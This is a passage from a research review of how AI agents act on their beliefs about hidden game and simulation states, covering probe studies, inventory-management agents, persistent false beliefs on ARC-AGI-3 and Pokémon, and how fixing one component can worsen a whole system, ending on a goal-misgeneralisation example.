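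One of their results also suggests that a model can play well without the belief they looked for. When the two types of opponent differed in their payoffs, the type was hardest to decode, yet Llama chose the best action 94% of the time. It may have worked directly from the opponent's past moves and the payoffs. The standard of good play is also debatable, because it assumes that the opponent's strategy is fixed, but the models were told in the prompt that players may adapt. A model could reasonably have expected the opponent to change its behaviour.

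### Impossible tic-tac-toe boards

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports a more extreme gap between what can be decoded from a model and how it behaves. Nagar and Tan used reinforcement learning to train three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, to choose moves in tic-tac-toe. They gave the models boards that can't arise in a legal game, such as one with five crosses and one nought. Probes separated impossible boards from possible ones perfectly at every layer, but the models still proposed moves as usual.

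This is weak evidence of a belief-action gap. As Nagar and Tan point out, nobody had trained the models to object to an impossible board, and the probes could partly rely on the number of pieces. They present the result only as an illustration. The right response is also unclear, since the task was to name a move and the boards still had empty squares.

Their interventions better test whether a network uses what a probe can read. They took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copied the network's activity at the answer position from one board to the other. After copying at layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 pairs. It gave that move in only 10 pairs without the change and in 12 when the activity came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect.

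A probe decoded whose turn it was from the middle layers with perfect accuracy. But when the researchers shifted the activity there along the direction that represents the turn, the model's move stayed the same, although random shifts of the same size disrupted it. So a fact can be perfectly decodable at a point in the network where changing it doesn't affect the choice. The network may still use that fact elsewhere, because later layers can get the original board from the rest of the prompt. This could also explain why copying activity at the earlier layers had no effect.

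Training greatly improved the models' play without making the tested facts easier to decode. Before training, the models chose a best move in 0.4% to 8% of positions when the researchers forced them to use the required answer format. After training, they did so in 27% to 76%. In the strongest model, probes were no better after training at detecting whether a player had to block or could force a win. The models may have learned to use information they already had. They may also have learned something outside the seven kinds of information the researchers tested.

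### Putting a price on each failure

In longer tasks it is harder to tell whether an agent misjudged the situation or responded badly to it. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a business simulation to separate the two. The simulation isn't a game in the usual sense, but it also requires acting on hidden information. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, including demand, port congestion and the state of a supplier, affect its costs. Each week the agent sees noisy signs of these conditions, places an order and explains its reasoning in writing.

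A comparison with a player that can see the hidden conditions would be unfair, because some of the difference in cost would come from things the agent had no way to know. The "fair oracle" in this study receives only the agent's own observations. It uses them to calculate the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest of a small set of actions. At the other extreme is a simple rule that ignores all the warning signs and always orders up to the same stock level. The agent's skill score is

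(cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of oracle).

In one run, the total cost was $9,101 with the simple rule, $6,932 with the oracle and $8,539 with Claude Sonnet 5. The agent therefore saved $562 of the $2,169 that the warning signs made it possible to save, for a score of 0.26.

Deb and Krishnan tested four agents on 50 scenarios, with one run of each. To see what the agents had noticed, they used another language model to check which problems each written explanation named.

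| Agent | Hidden problems named | Average delay (weeks) | Skill score | Scenarios cheaper than simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The agents noticed problems about equally well, but their costs differed greatly. Grok and DeepSeek were slightly quicker to name problems, yet on average they did worse than a rule that ignored those problems.

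Agents failed both by doing too little and by doing too much. During a long period of port congestion, Claude stopped ordering by sea even though its shelves were empty, because it counted 104 units in transit as sufficient stock. DeepSeek responded to a two-week canal closure by fixing its freight rate for four weeks, flying in goods and ordering 80 units, when it already had 117 on the way and demand was about 20 a week.

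Running out of stock is a poor measure of the gap between belief and action, since an agent can avoid it by overspending. The agents ran out in 24% to 34% of the weeks in which they had correctly named a problem, and in 11% to 19% of the weeks in which they had missed one. Severe problems are easier to notice and harder to cope with, and a shortage may result from an order placed weeks earlier, so this difference doesn't mean that noticing a problem made things worse.

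Deb and Krishnan conclude that the agents' main weakness was in acting rather than knowing, but part of the shortfall may come from not knowing how a problem would develop. An agent can name a problem without being able to predict its course. Claude knew that the port was congested but expected the delayed goods to start arriving sooner than they did, so its decision not to order partly reflected a wrong forecast. The oracle also had the simulation's true probabilities, such as how likely congestion is to continue for another week, while the agents had only a description in words.

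A third reference policy could separate the costs more clearly. It would choose actions by the oracle's method but start from the agent's stated probabilities. If this policy had cost a hypothetical $7,400 in the run above, $468 of Claude's extra cost would come from its less accurate beliefs and $1,139 from how it acted on them. Sobotka and colleagues made this kind of comparison in the matrix games by calculating the best action for each model's stated belief. In the stock simulation, the agents would have to state how likely each hidden condition was and how long they expected it to last, instead of only naming the current problems.

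## How wrong beliefs last in language-model agents

The agents in the stock simulation mostly recognised their problems and then responded badly. An agent can also fail by responding sensibly to a situation that doesn't exist, which can happen when a false statement gets into its context (the text and images the model receives with each request).

*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes an example from the puzzle game CN04, in which the player can click on a piece to select it. An agent pressed one key, saw a white piece move and wrote that only this piece could move. It never clicked on another piece, so it never saw any other piece move, and it failed the level. In all six successful plays of that level, the player clicked on another piece within nine actions.

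The error lasted because the agent's misreading of an event became part of its context, and the resulting plans left out the action that would have exposed the mistake. Looking for evidence doesn't always correct such an error. Another agent tried to test whether clicking selected a piece, but it clicked on the background. When nothing happened, it concluded that clicking didn't select pieces.

### Searching for an item that isn't in the game

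Long games give a false belief more time to spread. In Gemini Plays Pokémon, an independent developer had Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue, a role-playing game that takes people dozens of hours. The harness gave the model screenshots and data from the game's memory, and regularly replaced older history with a summary.

At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the agent became convinced several times that it needed the Tea and spent many hours looking for it.

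This false belief came from the model's training rather than from a misread event, but it was just as hard to correct during play. Not finding the Tea in one building doesn't show that it isn't in the next, so searching gave the model little evidence that its goal was wrong. Google's researchers call it "context poisoning" when false information reaches several parts of the context, such as the list of goals and the summary. Correcting the error in one part leaves it in the others, and the next summary may copy it again.

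For a second run, the developer told the model to play like a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This seems to have prevented several similar mistakes. The agent finished the game in both runs, so its false beliefs delayed it but didn't stop it. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has also beaten Pokémon FireRed, one of the remakes, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

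### When earlier mistakes cause new ones

An error in the context can do harm even if no later step depends on it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues showed this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that needs no strategy. The model receives a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn, it looks up a few words and adds their numbers to a running total.

The researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy on the hundredth turn. They counted an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model became, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models had the same problem. One plausible explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the way it began, and a history full of mistakes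 looks like the start of a text with more mistakes.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy in the hundredth turn no longer depended on how many earlier answers were wrong, because they worked out each update afresh instead of imitating their previous answers. Reinforcement learning may have contributed, since it rewards correct results rather than likely continuations.

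However, reasoning can't remove a false belief in the same way. In the adding task, the word list stays in the context, so the model can always go back to it. An agent in an unfamiliar game has no such list, and if its notes contain a wrong rule, careful reasoning from that rule leads to a wrong plan. The models in the rest of this section generally reason before they act, but some still kept a wrong theory for an entire level.

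### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games that test how agents learn unfamiliar rules. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the games avoid language and outside knowledge. The player isn't told the rules, the goal or what the controls do. Each game has several levels, and later levels usually add something new. The foundation has published 25 games and uses the others for testing.

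To set a standard, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. People could solve all of them. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is h and an agent completes the level in a actions, the agent receives

min(1.15, (h / a)²).

An agent scores nothing for a level it doesn't complete. The game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a game with seven levels, an agent that completes the first three at the human pace earns (1 + 2 + 3)/28, or about 21%. If it needs twice as many actions, it earns about 5%.

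A low score can mean either that an agent didn't work out the rules or that it took a long time to do so. An agent also uses up actions whenever it tests a belief.

### The key with the wrong colour

Aioanei and colleagues studied one public game, LS20, in particular detail. The player walks through a maze to a goal that opens only for the right key. A picture in the corner shows the current key, which has to match the goal in shape, colour and orientation. Stepping on certain tiles rotates the key or changes its colour or shape. Level 1 requires the player to rotate the key once, and level 3 introduces a tile that changes its colour.

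The agent used a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that runs on a single graphics processor. Its harness descended from the Duck, which, according to ARC Prize, treats each game as an interactive coding problem. Each turn, the model receives images of the board and writes a Python program that examines the game's record or plays one or more actions.

Aioanei and colleagues used the game's own code to replay four of the agent's games and seven by people, which showed which tile each action touched. Six of the seven people completed all seven levels. The agent got stuck on level 4 once, level 5 twice and level 6 once.

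The agent could evidently name an object without knowing when to use it. At the start of level 3, it named the new colour tile in all four games, and in one it called the tile a "color wheel". But in three of the four games it walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. All seven people stepped on the colour tile before the turning tile.

The agent's next steps don't look like careful inquiry, though it might have been testing whether colour mattered, which would be a reasonable but inefficient experiment. In the same games, it ran into a strip that throws the player to the next wall. It attributed this to a faulty program, a teleporter or moving walls, and spent five to nine replies on the question without changing its plan.

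### A success that fits two rules

A wrong theory is especially hard to notice when it works. In another LS20 game, the agent stepped on a white plus that rotates the key. The key now matched the goal, and the screen flashed. The agent concluded that it had collected the plus, as players collect items in many other games, and walked to the goal.

The goal opened, as it would have under either theory. If the plus was an item, the agent had collected it, and if it was a tile that turns the key, the key was now in the right position. Stepping on the plus again would have shown which theory was right, because the key would have turned again only if the plus was a tile. The agent discovered its mistake nine replies later and wrote that it had never collected the plus.

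A person in the study stepped back onto the plus at the same point, although this undid the match. Aioanei and colleagues call this "momentum in inquiry", meaning that a player keeps investigating an open question even when the way to the goal is clear. People turned the key a second time before entering the goal in nine of 18 games, and the agent did so in one of four.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because eleven of the human games used an older version of LS20 with a different starting position, and seven of the nine second turns happened there. In the current version, two of seven people turned the key again, which is hardly different from one of four. People may also have made the second turn by accident, and the researchers acknowledge that the recordings don't show the players' motives.

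Under the scoring rule, an agent has little reason to skip such a test. The human baseline for the first level of LS20 is 22 actions. An agent that takes 24 because it stepped off the tile and back on loses about 0.6 percentage points of the game's score. If it carries a wrong rule into level 3 and fails there, it loses all the credit for that level and the later ones, which make up as much as 25/28 of the score when played at the human pace.

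Larger models failed this way too. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models, which were among the strongest at the time. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written solution, and a person then checked their findings. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that clicking teleported its character, but the first level was easy enough that it won in 37 actions anyway. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus turned its theory into the rule that it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

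Opus tended to settle early on one theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including correct ones, but had trouble committing to any of them. In ar25, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect the game depends on, then went on comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. An agent that only generates more hypotheses may therefore avoid settling early on one but have trouble committing to any.

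Both models also applied rules from familiar games, as Gemini did with the Tea. GPT-5.5 mistook LS20 for a version of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and scored nothing.

### Wrong theories written as programs

Many agents for ARC-AGI-3 write their theory of the game as a program. The program takes a position and an action and calculates the next position, so the agent can try thousands of plans without using any real actions. A planner can exploit the program's errors, just as it can with the learned models described earlier. But anyone can read the program, and the agent can test it by checking its predictions against the results of past moves.

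The agent in Aioanei and colleagues' study rarely tested its predictions against recorded moves. It wrote 9,170 different programs in 100 games. Of these, 145 contained a function that predicted the next position, and only six of those included such a test. The agent may have tested some of the other functions in separate programs, so the true share could be higher.

In LS20, a bar on the screen shows how many moves the player has left. The agent printed 17 measurements of the bar. Eight suggested that each move used up four cells, and three contradicted this, but the agent wrote the four-cell rule into its route planner and used the planner without testing it. The planner found a 45-step route that should have ended with eight cells to spare, but the game ended at step 22. Once the rule was in the program, the agent could choose moves without looking at the contradictory measurements.

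A wrong program can also rule out the right answer. In the game CN04, the agent searched for a way to fit all the pieces together. Its program left out the offset of one piece and found no solution, so the agent rejected the correct goal. With the offset restored, the same search finds four solutions. In another game, M0R0, the agent's simulator prevented two squares from overlapping, which the level requires. The agent noticed this restriction and proposed pressing a key to see what would happen in the game itself, but then pressed a different key first.

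Stronger models use such programs more carefully. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes GPT-6 Astra playing a maze game with guards in a harness that let it run its own code. The model wrote one program to find routes, added others for combat and for moving patrols, and wrote another to compare its predictions with what it observed, a step the weaker agent usually left out.

### Why contrary evidence often isn't enough

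An agent with a wrong theory often has evidence that the theory is wrong. Aioanei and colleagues collected games in which the agent got stuck, mostly on levels it completed in other attempts. They had strong language models read 109 of these games alongside the source code and name the main cause of each failure. The most common cause, in 38 games, was a wrong theory of the level.

For 50 of the games, the readers also recorded how the agent handled its theory. The agent stated a theory in all 50. In 32 games it kept to its theory despite contrary evidence in its context, and in 15 it dismissed an important feature as decoration or animation. It was able to revise its theories, though, since it proposed a new rule after a failure in 31 games.

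The study can't establish how often the agent tested its theories. According to the first reading, the agent properly tested its rule before relying on it in 11 of the 50 games. A second reader reviewed 32 of these games without seeing the earlier judgements and found proper tests in 21, compared with eight in the first reading. The result depends largely on whether pressing a key "to see what happens" counts as a test. The researchers also chose the games because they contained failures, so the figures don't describe the agent's play in general.

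Sometimes the agent never saw the evidence, because it often played several actions in one turn and received images only of the board before and after. To see the boards in between, it had to look them up. In the game VC33, the fourth of seven clicks turned a bar orange, and the fifth turned it grey again. The agent left the bar out of its measurements, mentioned the orange colour only 32 actions later, and lost the level.

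The harness can cause false beliefs too. When the conversation became too long, the harness deleted the older half. In one game, the agent learned that passing over a coloured square changed the colour of its shape. Three levels later, after the harness had deleted that part of the conversation, the agent decided that colour didn't matter. In another game, the harness blocked a second "undo" because the first had changed nothing. The agent mistook the block for the game's response and concluded that "undo" had no effect.

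### Notes, reminders and second attempts

If an agent has overlooked a fact, telling it the fact should help. Aioanei and colleagues went back to points where the agent had misread its own data and asked the model for new replies. Some requests were unchanged, some added general advice that the model check its work, and some added a note with the missing fact. The next table shows how many of 16 replies chose the next step taken in a successful game, with a range where the researchers repeated the unchanged request.

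| Point in the game | Unchanged | Advice to check | Note with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR25: a control changes the object | 14 | 12 | 16 |
| R11L: a click places the piece | 7–8 | 3 | 15 |
| FT09, level 2: one cell copied wrongly | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| FT09, level 1: a pattern misread as matching | 1–4 | 1 | 11 |
| TU93: a move from the successful game | 0–3 | 2 | 4 |

The agent could use a fact once it had it, so the notes usually helped. The advice didn't help because a reminder to be careful didn't lead the agent to the fact.

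Better replies did not lead to clearly better games. The researchers built a package that supplied such notes during play, along with small test actions, error reports and the option to restart. The average score was 19.19 across 975 games with the package and 18.84 across 975 games without it. The difference is about half its standard error, so it could easily be chance. This doesn't show that the notes were useless, because the package also contained other things, and every addition takes up space in the context. With an earlier module that added a summary of the game to each turn, 41 to 43 levels were completed in ten games, compared with 45 without it, and the harness had to cut the conversation more often.

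To test a fix more precisely, the researchers developed a replay method. They restored both the board and the conversation at a chosen point in an old game and let the model continue ten times with the fix and ten times without it. Each continuation had the same token budget, and running out of tokens counted as failure. (Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.)

Starting from four points in failed games of VC33, DC22, WA30 and M0R0, the agent completed the level in 19 of 40 continuations without a fix. The original attempts had failed after using between 82,000 and 127,000 tokens on the level, while the successful continuations finished within 50,000 or 60,000. So if a developer tests a useless fix once from such a point, it has about a 50% chance of appearing to work.

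The agent could therefore complete these levels, and the original failures were partly bad luck. But the researchers restored each game at one chosen decision point. The 19 successes don't measure recovery from later points in the same game, where an agent that has already written a false theory into its plans and programs may recover much less often.

One fix was a short message about any colour that had appeared and disappeared within a turn. At the point in VC33 where the agent had missed the orange bar, completions rose from 9 of 20 to 17 of 20. At three points in other games, the agent mentioned the colour in 29 of 30 continuations but completed 14 of 30 levels, the same as without the message. In LS20, after a message about the strip that throws the player, the agent mentioned the throw immediately, but it visited the colour tile before trying the goal in 8 of 20 continuations, the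 same as without the message.

The researchers also trained the model to check its theories, using 736 replies it had rewritten to include a check. Afterwards, 82% of the replies that defined a rule also compared it with the record, up from 18%. But on the same 30 games, the model completed 55 levels instead of 141. Its typical reply had become more than three times as long, while the time limit for each game stayed the same. Since every training example contained a check, the model could not learn when a check was worth the time. The training may have harmed its play in other ways too, and the researchers ran the comparison only once.

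### The same model in a different harness

The harness controls what an agent remembers from one move to the next, so it can determine whether the agent keeps a belief and whether it keeps the reasons for that belief. General Modular Harness, the study described at the start of this report, found that turning on memory and perception modules helped in some games but not in others. The effect can be much larger in ARC-AGI-3.

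ARC Prize tests models with two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation instead of cutting it off. Neither harness contains game-specific information. The table gives results for GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort, along with two models from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

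| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no reasoning effort | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at its lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness at its highest. Remembering earlier work evidently helped it more than thinking longer about each move.

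A wrong belief may last because a note can record a conclusion without the observations behind it. A model that later reads "clicking teleports the player" can't tell whether it tested this or guessed it. If its earlier reasoning is still available, it can go back to the evidence. This explanation is likely but not established, because the Provider Adapter changes two things at once and ARC Prize doesn't report separate results for each.

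Keeping all the earlier reasoning also keeps the errors in it, but for models as strong as these, the benefit of remembering clearly outweighs that risk. This may not be true of weaker models.

The dispute over the right harness began with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% under the official conditions. The Decoder reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI kept the reasoning, turned on compaction and roughly tripled the score. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of the game cd82, in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests. ARC Prize replied that it uses the same settings for every company to keep the comparison fair. Both positions are reasonable, because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while OpenAI's setup shows what an agent built from the model can do.

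The model in the LS20 study did far better in another system. Aioanei and colleagues' best competition entry scored 34.38, while Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56 with the same base model on the same kind of hardware. Frieder's agents test their hypotheses with short sequences of actions. They record confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files that remain available when the conversation grows too long and is cut. This should keep an agent from losing confirmed rules or returning to hypotheses it has already rejected.

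The files may explain only part of the difference. Frieder also made the model generate text faster, and one of the selected entries switched to weights with additional training after six hours. Frieder attributes the results to the combined effect of many choices. Still, the comparison shows that this model is capable of more than its failures in LS20 suggest.

### Can AI handle unfamiliar games?

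Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, and colleagues argued in 2026 that AI cannot handle unfamiliar games. The first results on ARC-AGI-3 fit that claim. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on games that members of the public could solve without training.

The claim no longer holds for games of this kind. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% two weeks later, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September. By late November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Faisal, citing the foundation's announcement of 4 December, reports that Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% with the Standard harness.

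These models also succeed without extensive trial and error. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it learned to solve the games.

Togelius and colleagues could reply that ARC-AGI-3 covers only a narrow range of games. ARC Prize itself notes that the rules and goals are fixed and nothing is random. The player has unlimited time to think between moves, which isn't possible in most commercial video games. The hidden games also resemble the 25 public ones in their controls and appearance, so a model could have prepared for the style of game, though not for the individual rules. Luo and colleagues distinguish playing one game well from transferring that skill to another, where the controls, the objectives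 and the meaning of each action may all change. They describe agents such as SIMA 2 and NitroGen that use the same trained weights in several commercial games. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how well such transfer works.

Most of the evidence for lasting false beliefs comes from models that newer ones have surpassed. The search for the Tea involved a model from 2025. Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in models that answered without reasoning first. Three other examples come only from the compressed Qwen model: the trip to the goal with the wrong colour, the untested route planner and the rule forgotten after a cut. However, the false theory that survived a won level also appeared in Opus 4.7, one of the leading models in the spring of 2026.

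Many smaller and cheaper models still do badly on the benchmark. In the autumn of 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81% and Grok 4.7 10.05%. We don't yet know what goes wrong for the strongest models when they have only their own notes to rely on. GPT-6.2 Astra's score drops by almost 30 percentage points under those conditions, but the published scores don't separate levels it failed from levels it completed slowly, and they don't show whether a false note caused the drop.

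## Why repairing one component may not repair the agent

Giving an ARC-AGI-3 agent notes that corrected its misreadings improved its next step but did not clearly raise its scores. Making one component more accurate can make an agent play worse, because the other components may have adapted to the old errors.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a Pong agent has a perception component that reports the ball's height and a controller that moves the paddle. Perception always reports the ball two pixels too high. The controller learned from these faulty reports, so it aims two pixels below the reported height. The paddle is three pixels tall and hits the ball if its centre is within one pixel of the ball. The table shows what happens when the ball arrives at height 100.

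| Perception | Controller | Reported height | Paddle centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels too high | Aims two pixels lower | 102 | 100 | Hit |
| Corrected | Aims two pixels lower | 100 | 98 | Miss |
| Two pixels too high | Corrected | 102 | 102 | Miss |
| Corrected | Corrected | 100 | 100 | Hit |

Two components of an agent can have compensating errors, which cancel when both are present but do harm when only one is. Such components are entangled, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on the other. The agent's error is then non-monotonic, because improving one component can make the agent play worse.

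*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) traces such problems to missing specifications. Each step of a tax calculation has a right answer, so correcting one step should never make the result less correct, though it may expose a bug elsewhere. Nobody can specify the right output of a learned component for every input, and later components may learn to compensate for its usual mistakes.

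In the Pong example, retraining the controller would soon solve the problem, since it only has to learn a new offset, but other cases are harder.

### Correcting an image-captioning system

The main early evidence comes from two studies of systems that don't play games. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) examines a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the image. A language model, which doesn't receive the image, turns the words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then compares these captions with the image and picks one.

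To find out which component was most worth improving, the researchers paid people online to correct each component's output for 1,000 images. They left the rest of the system unchanged, fed it the corrected output, and had people judge the final captions.

| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
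| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected a better detector to help more than a better reranker. Correcting the detected activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, whether or not the objects were also correct. The drops were only about 7 and 11 images in 1,000, so they are weak evidence that the correction made captions worse overall.

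Individual images show more clearly how a correction can do harm. For one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the original caption placed the bear on top of it. With the corrected word list, the system described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, although there was no person in the photograph. It added the person because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses.

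Correcting all three components raised the share of satisfactory captions by 29.1 percentage points, close to the 27.5-point sum of the gains from correcting each one separately. Entanglement therefore affected individual captions much more than the average result. All the corrections and evaluations cost $1,850. The method works only if people can read and correct what one component passes to the next. They could do this for an agent that lists objects, but not for MuZero's internal states.

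### Harm that survives retraining

Nushi and colleagues left the later components unchanged. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked whether improving one component can still do harm after the later components have been retrained. They call an improvement self-defeating if the component gets better by its own measure but a component that depends on it gets worse, even after retraining.

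One study tested a system that might be part of a self-driving car. One network compares the images from two cameras and estimates how far each point shifts between them, called the disparity. Nearby points shift more, so the system can convert disparities into distances. Separate detectors then use the distances to find cars and pedestrians.

The original disparity network was trained to minimise errors in distance. A new version, trained to minimise errors in disparity, had a lower average disparity error (1.21 instead of 1.28). The researchers trained two types of detector on each version's output. The table shows the detectors' average precision in three dimensions, where higher is better, and includes detectors that received perfect disparities.

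| Detector | Original network | New network | Perfect disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

The new network's error was about 1.2 at every distance. The original network's error was 1.32 within 20 metres but only about 1.1 beyond that, where most of the cars were. The new network was therefore less accurate at the distances that mattered most for detecting cars.

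This doesn't explain the pedestrian results, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new network was more accurate. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the noisier data on distant ones probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues left distant pedestrians out of the training data, both detectors did better with the new network than with the original. Even then, Point-RCNN scored only 34.2, about the same as with the original network and the full training data.

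### Where the extra error comes from

Wu and colleagues explain such results by splitting the system's error into three parts. Let v be the upstream component, such as the disparity network, and w the downstream component that uses its output. L(w, v) is the average loss of the two together, and L* is the lowest loss any system could achieve. Let w† be the best conceivable downstream component for v's output, and w_H the best one that the chosen design can represent. Then

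L(w, v) − L* = [L(w†, v) − L*] + [L(w_H, v) − L(w†, v)] + [L(w, v) − L(w_H, v)].

The first bracket is the *upstream error*, which rises if v's output becomes less useful for the downstream task. In a game, a vision component might get better at locating objects on average but worse at locating the ball.

The *downstream approximation error* rises if the new output requires a rule that the downstream component can't represent, for example because the component can only separate "move up" from "move down" with a straight line.

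The last is the *downstream estimation error*, which rises if the component can represent the right rule but needs more training data to find it.

Developers judged v to be better by a measure that doesn't appear in any of the brackets, so an improvement on that measure may not lower the total. The car detectors probably had a higher upstream error, and the pedestrian detectors a higher approximation or estimation error.

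A system with two upstream components can also lose information that only the pair provided. Suppose two components advise a controller to attack or defend. Attacking is right in half of all positions, and both components advise it in those positions. The first component also wrongly advises attacking in 40% of positions, and the second does so in the remaining 10%. The controller is therefore always right if it attacks only when both components advise it.

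Developers then replace the first component with one that makes the same mistakes as the second. The first component's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the controller now receives the same output from both components and is wrong in at least 10% of positions. Retraining the controller can't help, because nothing in its input distinguishes those positions from the ones where attacking is right. Wu and colleagues call the cause an increase in *upstream compatibility error*.

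### Better moves, worse search

The error decomposition applies to game agents on any fixed set of positions, since it doesn't depend on what the components do. But the size of the losses can't be inferred from image captioning, because a game agent's move affects the positions it faces next, while a caption has no effect on the next photograph. A repair could therefore lead the agent into unfamiliar positions, or give it new experience from which the other components can learn.

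Early Go programs provide direct evidence. Before programs had good value networks, they judged a position by playing many quick simulated games from it and averaging the results. A simulation policy chose the moves for both sides.

Gelly and Silver (2007), in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, trained a policy for 9-by-9 Go. Playing directly against a hand-written policy, it won over 90% of games. But when each policy guided the simulations in a search, the program with the learned policy won only 9% of its games against the conventional program GnuGo, while the one with the hand-written policy won 49%. The same learned knowledge raised another version's win rate from 60% to 69% when it supplied starting values for moves in the search tree.

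*Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing* (Silver and Tesauro, 2009) explains this by distinguishing strength from balance. A strong policy has a small average squared error, where an error is the change in a position's true value caused by a mistake. A balanced policy may make large errors, but they add up to roughly zero over a simulated game, so the average result is accurate.

One artificial example compares two pairs of players in a game of 100 moves. The weak players each lose 0.5 points per move on average, while the stronger players lose 0.1 and 0.2. The players in each pair alternate, so each makes 50 moves. The weak players' losses cancel, but the stronger players' average result is off by 50 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 5 points.

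On small Go boards, further training also made a policy stronger by itself but weakened the search that used it. On the 5-by-5 board, the policy's Elo rating rose from 816 to 947, while the search's rating fell from 1,234 to 1,159. (A 200-point advantage corresponds to a 75% win rate.) On the 6-by-6 board, the policy rose from 531 to 850 and the search fell from 1,104 to 1,023. A policy trained for balance on the 5-by-5 board was rated only 719 by itself but 1,367 with search.

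Improving one component of an agent can make the whole agent play worse. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes an example from AlphaGo. Reinforcement learning produced a policy network that won over 80% of games against one trained on human moves, but AlphaGo played better when the weaker network guided its search, presumably because human players consider a wider range of promising moves. The stronger policy was still useful for training, since a value network trained on its games worked better than one based on the weaker policy.

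### Better planning towards the wrong goal

In the Go programs, a better policy interfered with the way the search used it. A repair can also do harm when the search or planner works well but has the wrong goal. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent with a transition model that predicts what an action leads to and a reward model that predicts how much reward the result will bring. PlaNet has this design. They argue that if the reward model is systematically wrong, a better transition model could make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

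In an invented example based on CoinRun, the left route leads to a coin worth 5 points, and the right route leads to the end of the level, which is worth nothing. The reward model values the coin correctly but values the end of the level at 8 points, because the coin was always there in training. The agent would complete either route 90% of the time, but its original transition model predicts only a 50% chance of completing the right route.

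| | Left: predicted reward | Right: predicted reward | Choice | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transition model | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.5 × 8 = 4.0 | Left | 4.5 |
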